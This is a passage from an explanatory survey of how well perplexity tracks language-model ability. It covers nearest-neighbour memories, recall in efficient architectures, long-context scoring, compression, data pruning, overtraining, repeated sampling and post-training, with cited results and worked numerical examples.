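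New text also has practical limits. Tan and colleagues cannot guarantee that no model had seen any of it, since developers don't always give complete training dates and a newly published page may copy an older one. People may have written some of it with the help of a language model, which could favour related models. The July texts are now public and future models may train on them, so the researchers have to keep collecting new ones.

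## Models that predict text better without doing tasks better

A model with low perplexity on new text predicts that text well, but the tokens that lowered the perplexity may not be the ones a task depends on. The best-documented example is a method that greatly improves prediction by looking up similar passages.

### Nearest-neighbour memory

Khandelwal and colleagues at Stanford and Facebook suspected that recognising similar contexts is easier than predicting the next word. An English speaker can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should be followed by the same words, even if they can't name any of his books. In *Generalization through Memorization*, they gave a trained transformer a searchable memory without changing its weights, and called the result a nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM.

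To build the memory, they ran the model over a collection of text and stored a pair for every word. One half of the pair is a list of 1,024 numbers from the model's last layer, which represents the preceding text. The other half is the word that came next. For WikiText-103 the memory holds 103 million pairs. To predict a new word, the system finds the 1,024 stored contexts closest to the current one, and each adds weight to the word that followed it:

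p_kNN(w) ∝ Σ exp(−dᵢ)

The sum covers the neighbours whose next word was w, and dᵢ is the squared distance to neighbour i. The system then blends the result with the model's prediction, as Grave and colleagues did with their cache, giving the neighbours a weight of λ and the model 1 − λ.

A weight of λ = 0.25 gave the lowest perplexity on validation text. Perplexity on the test set fell from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the memory contained only text that the model had already trained on. Larger memories helped more. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, and one trained on nearly 3 billion tokens had 15.17. Giving the first model a memory of the nearly 3 billion tokens cut its perplexity to 13.73, lower than that of the model trained on them.

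Some researchers concluded from these 2019 results that a model trained on poor or outdated text could make up for it with a good memory. Later tests of what such models can do were much less encouraging.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, had a small GPT-2 model continue 5,000 Wikipedia passages with and without a retrieval memory. The memory lowered the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. Automatic measures of the writing showed no consistent improvement, and three English teachers and editors who compared 45 pairs of continuations preferred the plain model 51% of the time. The human comparison rules out a large improvement but not a small one. There were only 135 judgements, the raters found over a third of them difficult, and all three agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs.

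Part of the explanation is that the memory raised the probability of the correct token only 42% of the time and lowered it the other 58%. The average can still improve because blending limits the size of each loss but allows much larger gains. If no neighbour has the right next word, that word keeps three quarters of its original probability, a loss of 0.29 nats, which is the largest possible. If the model gives a rare name a probability of 0.001 and the neighbours give it 0.8, the blend gives it about 0.2, a gain of 5.3 nats, which offsets 18 of the largest losses.

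This trade-off lowers perplexity but is bad for writing. A model that continues a story doesn't have to produce the same name the original author used, so the large gains help little, while slightly worse predictions at most other positions can do harm. Wang and colleagues also found that the memory's predictions became less certain relative to the model's own as the generated text got longer. They suspect that the model's writing becomes less like the human text in the memory, which makes useful neighbours harder to find.

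Memory may not account for most of the gain. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, recovered 55% of it without retrieval, by combining predictions from two of the model's internal representations of the context.

*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the memory helps most with rare patterns such as names and facts, as Khandelwal and colleagues thought, and found the opposite. For words that appeared fewer than about 100,000 times in a memory of 117 million tokens, the retrieved neighbours gave the correct word a lower probability, on average, than the model did. Most of these words did not appear among them.

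This doesn't quite refute the original explanation, because Nishida and colleagues compared average probabilities, whereas perplexity depends on average log probabilities. Suppose a rare name occurs twice. The model assigns it probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, and the neighbours assign it 0 and 0.4. The neighbours have the lower average, but blending their predictions with the model's still reduces the total loss by more than 4 nats, because the loss falls by 4.6 nats on the second occurrence and rises by only 0.3 on the first. A memory can therefore be unreliable on rare words and still get much of its perplexity gain from a few of them.

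### Tests of reasoning with a memory

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added memories to three much stronger models and tested them on 22 datasets. One memory held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks. Each memory lowered perplexity on the kind of text it held and raised it on the other kind.

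On tasks that a model can solve largely by matching patterns, such as judging whether a review is positive, the memories often helped a little. Llama 2's accuracy on customer reviews rose from 74.6% to 77.0% with the first memory. Questions that need several facts or steps gave a different result. The table shows scores without and with that same memory on HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from different Wikipedia articles), ARC-Challenge and GSM8K:

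| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia | HotpotQA | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.63 → 9.74 | 22.7 → 22.5 | 41.8 → 38.3 | 14.8 → 12.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.70 → 9.32 | 25.1 → 24.5 | 44.9 → 43.9 | 45.7 → 44.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.72 → 9.29 | 21.0 → 20.8 | 46.4 → 46.2 | 36.3 → 36.5 |

Across six tests of knowledge and three models, adding the memory lowered the score in 17 of 18 comparisons. Geng and colleagues conclude that the memory hurts reasoning, but 14 of those falls were smaller than one percentage point, so it is safer to conclude only that the better perplexity brought no benefit on these tasks.

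In one of their examples, the plain model is asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK and answers Tesco. The memory retrieves a news story in which "Supermarket giant" comes just before "Asda", and the combined system wrongly answers Asda. The two contexts are similar, and "Asda" is a plausible next word, but the similarity doesn't indicate which chain is largest.

Poor retrieval explains only part of the problem. The researchers also built memories that contained the test questions and their answers, so the right answer was always among the neighbours. On HotpotQA, the perplexity of the answers fell from 158 to 8, but accuracy rose only from 25% to 50%. The blending weight may explain much of this. Suppose λ is 0.1, the smallest value they considered, and all the neighbours give the right token. That token's probability is then at least 0.1, so its perplexity can't exceed 10. But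 if the model had given a wrong token a probability of 0.5 and the right one close to 0, the wrong token still has 0.45 after blending, so the system still chooses it.

Geng and colleagues had chosen λ, along with the other settings, to minimise perplexity. When they instead chose it to make the correct answers to a few OpenBookQA (elementary science) and HotpotQA questions as likely as possible, λ fell almost to zero, so the model hardly used the memory.

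Newer systems replace the search with a trained network. In *MLP Memory* (2025), the network learns to imitate the search results. *Memory Decoder* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports that kNN-LM lowers the probabilities of function words such as "on", while its own method keeps them closer to the original model's. That should reduce the many small losses that Wang and colleagues found.

Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, point out that a network trained only to imitate the search is trained without the predictions it will later be combined with. It can learn the search results well and still overturn a correct answer. They trained their own memory, ResMem, to improve the combined prediction, so it learns little at positions where the original model is already right. Across five sets of factual questions, ResMem corrected 11% more of the original model's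 errors than *MLP Memory* did and overturned 21% fewer of its correct answers.

Overall, the share of answers that matched exactly rose only slightly, from 25.9% to 26.7%. ResMem also had the lowest perplexity on the reference answers, so perplexity did identify the better system when the researchers measured it on the answers.

### Recalling earlier text

A model can also lack an important ability with hardly any effect on its perplexity. Attention lets a transformer compare the current token with every earlier one, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. By 2023, several groups had built models that needed less computation by using gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using weights that depend mainly on how far back each token is rather than on which token it is. These models came close to transformers in perplexity.

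In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models of the two kinds and found that the leading gated convolutions trailed by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. They then looked for the tokens responsible. If a story mentions "Ottoline Marsh" and "Ottoline" appears again a page later, a reader can fill in the surname by remembering the first mention. The researchers call this ability associative recall. To find tokens that depend on this ability in ordinary text, they picked out word pairs that had already occurred in the passage but were rare in the training data, so that a model could not simply have memorised them.

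These tokens made up only 6.4% of the text but explained 82% of the gap. A small average gap can therefore hide a large one on a few tokens. If two models differ by 0.05 nats per token on average, and the difference is distributed this way, the gap on those tokens is 0.64 nats, so the worse model gives the right token only about half as much probability as the better one. On the rest of the text the gap is 0.01 nats, which is too small to notice.

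On associative recall itself, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a gated convolution with 1.4 billion. Attention can find the earlier "Ottoline" wherever it is and copy what came next, but a gated convolution can't do this with its fixed pattern of distances, because the distance to the earlier mention varies from one text to the next. Arora and colleagues also showed that, to solve such problems, a gated convolution needs to get wider as the text gets longer, while attention doesn't.

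Adding a small amount of attention, only where the text called for recall, closed 97.4% of the gap while using less computation than full attention.

Later work suggests that this was the right repair. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at Nvidia, 2024) compared models with 8 billion parameters trained on the same data. The pure Mamba models, which compress earlier text into a summary of fixed size, matched or beat the transformer on many tests but did worse at copying from the prompt, such as looking up a number in a phone book. A hybrid in which only 7% of the layers used attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. Companies now release hybrids as products, including IBM's Granite 4.0-H and Liquid AI's LFM2.

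This qualifies the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that architecture hardly matters when the training data is the same. Their tests required little recall from a long prompt, which is where these architectures differ most. Because using attention in 7% of the layers can remove most of the difference, the difference is a practical problem only for models with too little attention or none. A developer who compared architectures only by perplexity could still build such a model without noticing its weakness in recall.

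### Long documents

This problem gets worse as documents get longer, because nearly every token is predictable from the last few paragraphs. If only 20 tokens in a 32,000-token report depend on something many pages back, a model that gives each of them a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.9 has a perplexity only 0.3% higher. Predicting the report's writing style slightly better would more than offset that increase.

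Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, proposed scoring only the tokens that depend on distant text. To find them, they have one model predict the document twice, once with all the preceding text in view and once with only the most recent part. For each token xᵢ, they calculate the difference

Dᵢ = log p(xᵢ | all preceding text) − log p(xᵢ | recent text only)

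A token counts as a key token if Dᵢ is above one threshold and its log-probability with the full text is above another. The second condition is needed because the full text might raise a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million. That is a large difference in logarithms, but the model still hasn't predicted the token. Their measure, LongPPL, is the ordinary perplexity formula averaged over the key tokens alone:

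LongPPL = exp(−(1/|K|) Σ log p(xᵢ | all preceding text))

K is the set of key tokens, |K| is their number, and the sum covers only tokens in K. A single model can select the key tokens, so that all the models under test are scored on the same ones.

Fang and colleagues compared ordinary perplexity and LongPPL with scores on LongBench, a collection of tasks that use long documents. Ordinary perplexity had essentially no correlation with the scores. LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96, so models with a lower LongPPL almost always did better. Distant context did affect the models' predictions, but ordinary perplexity hid the effect by averaging over all tokens.

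LongPPL relies on a model to choose the key tokens, so it leaves out any token that depends on a clue that model can't use, such as one from 50 pages back. It is therefore most trustworthy for comparing models that are no better at using long documents than the one that chose the tokens. It also counts a repeated name the same way as a conclusion that takes understanding, and names are much more common.

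The result dates from 2024, and researchers still use average loss to compare models on long texts, as Tandon and colleagues did in 2025 for their test-time training method. Since that method drops details as it reads, a score for the tokens that depend on distant text would also be useful.

### Compressed models

Developers compress models to run them on cheaper hardware. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning sets many weights to zero. Researchers often check the compressed model by measuring its perplexity on WikiText, since this takes little time and needs no set of questions and answers.

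*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's test score can stay stable while many of its answers change. Suppose compressing a model causes it to get 50 questions wrong that it previously got right, and 48 right that it previously got wrong, on a test of 1,000 questions. Its accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but nearly 10% of its results have changed. The paper calls these changes flips. Larger models had fewer flips, but Llama 2 70B still flipped 3% to 8% of its answers when quantised to 4 bits. Perplexity can also stay stable while individual predictions change, because better predictions of some tokens offset worse predictions of others.

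A model can flip an answer without having lost an ability. If it was almost undecided between two answers, a small disturbance can change which one it picks, and the original answer was little better than a guess. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) reports that in tests of social bias on 50 quantised models, up to 21% of responses flipped without any change in the overall score, mostly where the original model was least certain. Flips matter more to someone who has already checked the original model's answers, because those checks may no longer hold.

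Compression can also damage one kind of task much more than another. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, compressed Llama 3.1 8B in six ways and tested it on financial tasks. Some were classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a news sentence, and others asked questions that mostly required calculations from reports and tables. The uncompressed model had a perplexity of 7.22 and average scores of 65.4 on classification and 62.7 on numerical questions. The table gives the points each compressed version lost:

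| Method | Type | Perplexity on WikiText | Loss on classification | Loss on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | Quantisation | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | Quantisation | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | Quantisation | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | Quantisation | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | Pruning | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda | Pruning | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Perplexity ranks the six methods correctly for classification. For numerical questions, GPTQ has the second-best perplexity but the third-worst loss, so Ye and colleagues conclude that perplexity doesn't rank the methods correctly there. They are right, but GPTQ is the only method out of place, and the rank correlation between perplexity and loss is still 0.83. GPTQ's loss is also only 0.4 points greater than RTN's. Its comparison with AWQ is better evidence of a mismatch, because AWQ had a worse perplexity but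 did better on all four sets of numerical questions.

More seriously, a single perplexity figure can't show which abilities a method has damaged. Wanda kept about 70% of the original score on classification but only 35% on numerical questions. One likely reason is that an error in any of the many steps of a numerical answer can spoil it, whereas classification only requires ranking a few labels correctly. Pruning also made some models ramble. The worst affected reached the 2,048-token limit on about 45% of questions, usually because it repeated itself or strayed from the problem. The uncompressed model reached the limit on fewer than 4%.

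### Words a model can write but not define

Singh and colleagues tested a narrower ability. They gave 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite", to 27 models in the compressed formats people download to run at home. In one test the model had to use a given word in sentences, and in the other it had to define it.

At the strongest compression, about 2.6 bits per weight, small models often included a given word in a sentence but failed to define it correctly. The 1-billion-parameter Granite model included the word in 89% of its sentences, down from 91%, but the share of words it defined correctly fell from 84% to 48%. Before compression, it correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterwards, its output described "dirge" as not a recognised English word, but it still produced the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe."

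This contrast is less surprising than it sounds, because the prompt supplied the word and the first test checked only that the model had included it, so a model could pass by copying. Comparing definitions of rare and common words gives stronger evidence, because the task is the same for both. The Granite model lost 44% of its correct definitions of rare words but only 12% of its correct definitions of common ones, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. Among the rare words, it also lost more definitions of the rarest ones.

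Perplexity gave little warning of how large the loss would be:

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Increase | Correct definitions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0-H 1B | 11.80 | 17.42 | 47.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.71 | 11.16 | 44.7% | 3.6% |

The two models had almost the same increase in perplexity, but one lost twelve times as large a share of its definitions as the other. Absolute perplexity was no better at predicting how many words a model could define. A compressed Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and an uncompressed one with half a billion both had a perplexity of about 15.3, but the first could define 47% of the words and the second 68%.

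This makes sense given how rarely the words occur. The median word on the list appears about once in 4.6 million words of English, and Singh and colleagues measured perplexity on roughly 50,000 tokens. All the words on the list together would probably appear only a handful of times in a text that short. When one did appear, perplexity would reflect the probability the model assigned to it, not whether the model could give its meaning.

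But perplexity was still useful. Across the nine compressed models for which Singh and colleagues measured it, the rank correlation between the rise in perplexity and the share of definitions lost was 0.96. One model's perplexity rose from 9 to 21,797, an immediate sign that the file was broken, and its output was gibberish. Someone choosing between compressed models can use perplexity to reject the worst ones, but needs a direct test to check whether a particular ability survived. Size is also a useful guide, since the standard 4-bit version caused no clear loss of definitions in any model with at least 1 billion parameters.

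### Where optimisation played a part

Goodhart's law applies only if selecting for low perplexity caused the gap between prediction and ability. Of these cases, kNN-LM fits best. Researchers set the memory's weight to minimise perplexity, but when Geng and colleagues tuned it for two tasks instead, it fell almost to zero. Adjusting only a few settings to lower perplexity was enough to make the system rely on a memory those tasks didn't need, which is the causal kind of Goodhart effect.

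The long-document results show only that perplexity is a coarse measure. Fang and colleagues didn't choose their models for low perplexity, and the key tokens were too few to affect the average. Most of the recall results also show only that perplexity is coarse. Training lowered the loss of both the transformers and the gated convolutions, and the difference in recall came from their design. If developers kept choosing more efficient architectures for their perplexity and recall got worse as a result, that would be a Goodhart effect, but *Zoology* did not test this.

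Compression mostly belongs with the coarse measures too, because the damage comes from removing information from the weights, not from trying to lower perplexity. GPTQ may be a partial exception because it uses sample text to decide how to adjust the weights. Ye and colleagues took both that sample and the perplexity test from WikiText, which could have made perplexity understate the damage. When they used examples of financial tasks as the sample, GPTQ regained 3.0 of the 5.5 points it had lost on numerical questions. But those examples also had the same format as the test questions, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the original gap came from fitting the model to WikiText.

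## When lowering the loss in training makes a model less useful

Goodhart effects should be easier to find in pretraining, which tunes every weight in a model for perplexity, than in the nearest-neighbour memory, where researchers tuned only a few settings. The first place to look for them is the choice of training data.

### Choosing the training data

Developers discard much of the text they collect. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, used a small model's perplexity to decide what to discard. They trained a reference model with 125 million parameters on 26 billion tokens, then used it to score every sample in the Pile, which has 22 kinds of text, and Dolma, which is mostly web pages. When they kept half of each dataset, the samples with the highest perplexity worked best for the Pile, and those near the median worked best for Dolma.

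They then trained larger models on the full and the pruned datasets, using the same number of tokens for each, and tested them on 33 question-answering tasks. They rescaled the scores so that 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score. The models in this table have 1 billion parameters:

| Training data | Perplexity on test text from the full dataset | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Pile, full | 7.83 | 13.73 |
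| Pile, pruned | 8.51 | 15.62 |
| Dolma, full | 13.53 | 13.84 |
| Dolma, pruned | 14.33 | 15.35 |

A developer who chose between the full and pruned data by perplexity would have picked the worse model both times.

Pruning changes the word frequencies that a model learns from its training data, so its perplexity on the full dataset can rise even if it learned no less. Suppose a phrase has two possible next words, and the first follows it 60% of the time in the full dataset but 40% in the pruned one. A model that learns the pruned text perfectly will have a loss 0.08 nats above the minimum at that position in the full text. The increase on the Pile was also 0.08 nats per token, so modest shifts of this kind could account for all of it.

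Models with 3 billion parameters also improved, by 2.04 points on the Pile and 0.59 on Dolma. But scores on symbolic problem solving fell in all four comparisons, from 4.88 to 2.91 in the worst case. Ankner and colleagues tried several pruning rules on each dataset and chose the best, which would inflate the results if they compared the rules on the same tasks.

Pruning can lower perplexity. *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* (2024) tested a model with 125 million parameters on text from outside its training collection. Without pruning, its perplexity was 90.23. Removing 40% of the training text according to perplexity lowered this to 84.19, while removing 40% at random raised it to 93.73.

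The choice of measure can also change which method looks worthwhile. *When Less is More* (2023) compared reference models by the perplexity of the models trained on the data they selected. The largest reference model, with 52 billion parameters, gave a result 2.2% better than one with 124 million, which suggests that good pruning needs a big reference model. Ankner and colleagues measured task scores instead and found that a small reference model was enough for a clear improvement.

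Measuring perplexity on any text favours training data that resembles that text, as Lourie and colleagues found with web text and code. Developers therefore often train a small model on each candidate mixture of data and compare benchmark scores. These scores are closer to measuring the abilities they want, but choosing data this way makes the benchmarks a target too, and an average score can hide a decline like the one in symbolic problem solving.

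### Training for longer

More pretraining normally lowers the loss and improves test scores. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that it can still make a model worse after post-training. They took released checkpoints from the 3-trillion-token training run of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on example conversations, using the learning rate that gave it the best instruction-following.

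Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints with more pretraining always did better. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction-following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several tests of reasoning and knowledge. Its performance fell to the same level as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though "catastrophic" overstates the size of these losses.

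The effect varied with the task and the model. When OLMo-1B was trained to answer questions about images, its scores on images kept improving with more pretraining, but its scores on some text tasks fell. The effect didn't appear in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, even after 3 trillion tokens, possibly because they had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If that ratio determines when the decline starts, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion tokens before its scores began to fall, but these experiments can't confirm that.

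Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to growing sensitivity, meaning that the same change to a model's weights does more damage after longer pretraining. To test this, they trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had been pretrained for longer, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. As pretraining got longer, perplexity after the change fell at first, because the benefit of more pretraining outweighed the extra damage. Eventually the damage grew faster than the benefit, and perplexity rose.

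They explain this with a simple linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. In the idealised case, learning another feature of strength σ changes the expected loss after noise by

2dγ²σ − σ²

where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. The second term is the benefit of learning the feature, and the first is the extra damage from noise. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.1. A feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25 and adds 0.05 of damage, so it is worth learning. A feature of strength 0.05 lowers the loss by 0.0025 but adds 0.005 of damage. Late in training only weak features remain, so each one makes the network slightly better before the noise and slightly worse after it.

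Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, 2026) also found that later checkpoints lose more ability during fine-tuning, but attribute this mainly to the learning rate, which developers usually reduce towards the end of pretraining. Rofin and colleagues argue that this reduction lets the model settle in a sharper region, where small changes to the weights have large effects.

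A single weight θ with loss ½sθ² shows why, where s is the sharpness. One training step with learning rate η changes the weight to

θ − ηsθ = (1 − ηs)θ

If the sharpness s is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum and ends further from it than it started. A high learning rate therefore keeps the model out of sharp regions that it could enter at a lower rate.

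Their best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then reduced it. The model's sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. The ability it lost in fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of training tokens were the only cause, both should have risen throughout pretraining.

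This probably explains part of the OLMo-1B result, because the model's later checkpoints also had lower learning rates. The explanation is harder to apply to the small models, since Springer and colleagues reduced the learning rate to zero in every run and the longer runs still produced more sensitive models, though the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and most of their models had between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

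Both groups found that fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate does less damage. Rofin and colleagues compared models fine-tuned to the same loss at different rates, and those trained with smaller rates kept more of their general ability. But Springer and colleagues found that a rate low enough to prevent the damage can also stop a model from learning its new task well.

Overtraining resembles the extremal kind of Goodhart effect, because lowering the loss helps up to a point and then hurts. But in the small models, perplexity measured on web text after fine-tuning showed the damage. Perplexity would mislead a developer only if they measured it before fine-tuning and assumed the improvement would last.

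### Overconfidence and repeated attempts

Fine-tuning can also make a model too confident. This matters when a program can check answers, as with computer code or formal proofs, because the user can then sample many answers and keep one that passes. The usual measure is pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is right. If the model gives a correct answer to a problem with probability p, then

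pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12,000 mathematics problems with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The model had to give its answer directly, without showing any working. They tested it on 500 other problems after each pass through the training data:

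| Passes through the data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training made the model better with one attempt and much worse with many. They saw the same pattern with a 70-billion-parameter model.

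Extra attempts at a problem help only if the model sometimes changes its answer. Suppose a test has two problems. An overconfident model gives the right answer to the first with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.0001. A hedged model gives the right answer to each with probability 0.1.

| Attempts | Overconfident model | Hedged model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% |
| 16 | 50% | 81% |
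| 256 | 51% | Almost 100% |

The hedged model does better from the seventh attempt onwards. The overconfident model solves the first problem almost immediately but nearly always repeats the same wrong answer to the second.

The average loss on the right answers is 4.66 nats for the overconfident model and 2.30 for the hedged one, so held-out loss would favour the hedged model, which does better with many attempts. The trouble in the experiment probably came from overfitting. The model could keep lowering its loss on the 12,000 training problems by becoming more certain of answers it had already seen, but it also became more confident on new problems, where many of its confident answers were wrong. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to keep lowering the training loss, but a much weaker reason to distrust loss on new problems.

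Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train directly for success over N attempts, replacing the usual loss of −log p with

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

The gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero as the model becomes likely to find the answer within N attempts. For N = 256, it is 88% as large as the cross-entropy gradient when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1%, 21% as large at 1%, and almost zero at 5%. Training therefore does little to make the model certain of easy answers, so the model keeps some probability for alternatives.

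The problem was milder when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. With ordinary training, success over 64 attempts rose from 51.2% after one pass to 61.7% after three, then slipped to 60.9% after five, a drop that could be chance. The modified loss reached 64.3% after five passes but lowered success on a single attempt from 9.9% to 7.8%, so the best loss depends on how many attempts the user can make. Current models usually reason at length before answering a mathematics problem, so these smaller effects are a better guide to how they would behave than the steep falls in the first table.

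### Why coverage can predict success when loss does not

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask which pretrained model a developer should choose if post-training or repeated sampling will follow. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, samples answers from the model and makes the successful ones more likely. If the model gives a good answer with probability 1%, 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain one. If the probability is one in a million, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and training will usually have nothing to reinforce.

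Their measure, the coverage profile, counts how often the model gives a response far too little probability. If p(y|x) is the true probability of response y to prompt x, and q(y|x) is the model's, then

Cov_N = the probability that p(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N

for a prompt and response drawn from the data. Despite its name, this is a failure rate, so lower is better. Cov_100 = 5% means that 5% of responses drawn from the data get at most a hundredth of their true probability from the model.

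The excess loss over the entropy floor is the average logarithm of the same ratio. Coverage measures how often the ratio exceeds a limit, so two models with the same excess loss can differ greatly in coverage. Suppose model E gives every response in the data 1/148 of its true probability and puts the remaining probability on responses that never occur. Its excess loss is ln 148, or about 5 nats per response. Model F is almost exactly right on 95% of responses but gives the other 5% a probability e^100 times too low. Its excess loss is also about 5 nats per response.

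| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss per response | 5 nats | About 5 nats |
| Cov_100 | 100% | 5% |
| Cov_1000 | 0% | 5% |

Model F is better for someone who can sample only a few responses. With thousands of samples, model E can produce nearly anything reasonably common in the data, while model F will still miss the same 5%. If each response is 1,000 tokens long, the excess loss is 0.005 nats per token, so both models have a perplexity just 0.5% above the lowest possible.

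A low loss does guarantee some coverage, but the guarantee is weak. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ excess loss / (ln N − 1)

for any N greater than e, with the excess loss in nats per response. For an excess of 5 nats and N = 1,000, this says only that coverage fails at most 85% of the time. To guarantee a failure rate of 10% from the loss alone, N would have to be about 10^22. The guarantee also tends to weaken as responses get longer, because small errors on each token add up.

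The paper's main result is more favourable to next-token prediction. It is a proof that, under certain assumptions, training to predict text gives good coverage even when the excess loss is large. For example, if a response occurs once in 1,000 examples on average, there is a 61% chance that it never appears in a training set of 500. A model that copies the observed frequencies will then give it a probability of zero, which makes the expected loss infinite. But coverage fails on only 0.1% of responses, because it depends on how common such cases are and not, like the loss, on how far the model's probabilities are off.

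Chen, Huang and colleagues tested this with small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. The excess loss fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. When they sampled many answers, coverage predicted success better than loss did. The final loss grew in proportion to path length, but coverage stayed about the same.

Nobody can calculate coverage directly for ordinary text, because its true probabilities are unknown. The paper proposes a tournament between candidate models instead. For each model and each rival, the developer counts the held-out responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the model does. The winner is the model whose highest count is the lowest. In the graph experiment, this picked better checkpoints than choosing by lowest loss.

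The theory assumes that good answers are fairly common in the pretraining data, and most of it also assumes that some model of the chosen type could match the data exactly. It shows that coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when sampling many answers and keeping the best. The link is less certain for reinforcement learning, because researchers don't yet know the minimum that a starting model needs. The graph experiments are also very different from training a full-sized language model, so coverage has good theoretical support but has had little testing in practice.

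### What post-training does to perplexity

Post-training often raises perplexity on ordinary text because it trains the model to do something other than predict that text. Suppose web pages follow "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 70% of the time, "Sydney" 20% of the time and some other word 10% of the time. A pretrained model that matches these frequencies has a loss of 0.80 nats on the next word and a perplexity of 2.2. After post-training, the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 99% and split the rest equally between the other two options. Its loss on the web pages doubles to 1.60 nats and its perplexity rises to 4.9, even though it now answers correctly more often.

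*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) was an early demonstration that post-training can matter more than size. Researchers at OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 models on example answers and on people's judgements of which answers were better. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The training also lowered scores on some standard language tests, and the researchers reduced this drop by mixing in more of the original pretraining.

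OpenAI's GPT-4 report found that post-training made the model's calibration much worse on a set of MMLU questions. Calibration is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Before post-training, when the model gave an answer a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time, and the match was similarly close at other probabilities. As the example of models C and D showed, poor calibration can raise a model's loss even if its answers stay the same.

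More recent experiments also found that fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models with 30 million parameters on mathematics, code and question answering, and perplexity on web text rose, especially at high learning rates. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 billion parameters to follow instructions, and all four lost some accuracy on tests of general ability. These models are far smaller than the ones most people use, so the results don't show how much fine-tuning harms current systems.

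Perplexity on ordinary text is a poor way to rank post-trained models. Higher perplexity may mean that a model has lost something it learned earlier, or only that it now writes like an assistant instead of a typical web page. Chat models are also trained on text in a particular format, and a model may do badly on a plain web page because the page lacks that format.

Scoring the models on good answers to users' questions avoids some of these problems, but a question can have many good answers, and a model that words its answer differently from the reference will get a worse score. Models that reason before answering are even harder to score. As Chen, Raventós and colleagues point out, the probability of a final answer is the sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it:

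p(answer | question) = Σ p(reasoning, answer | question)

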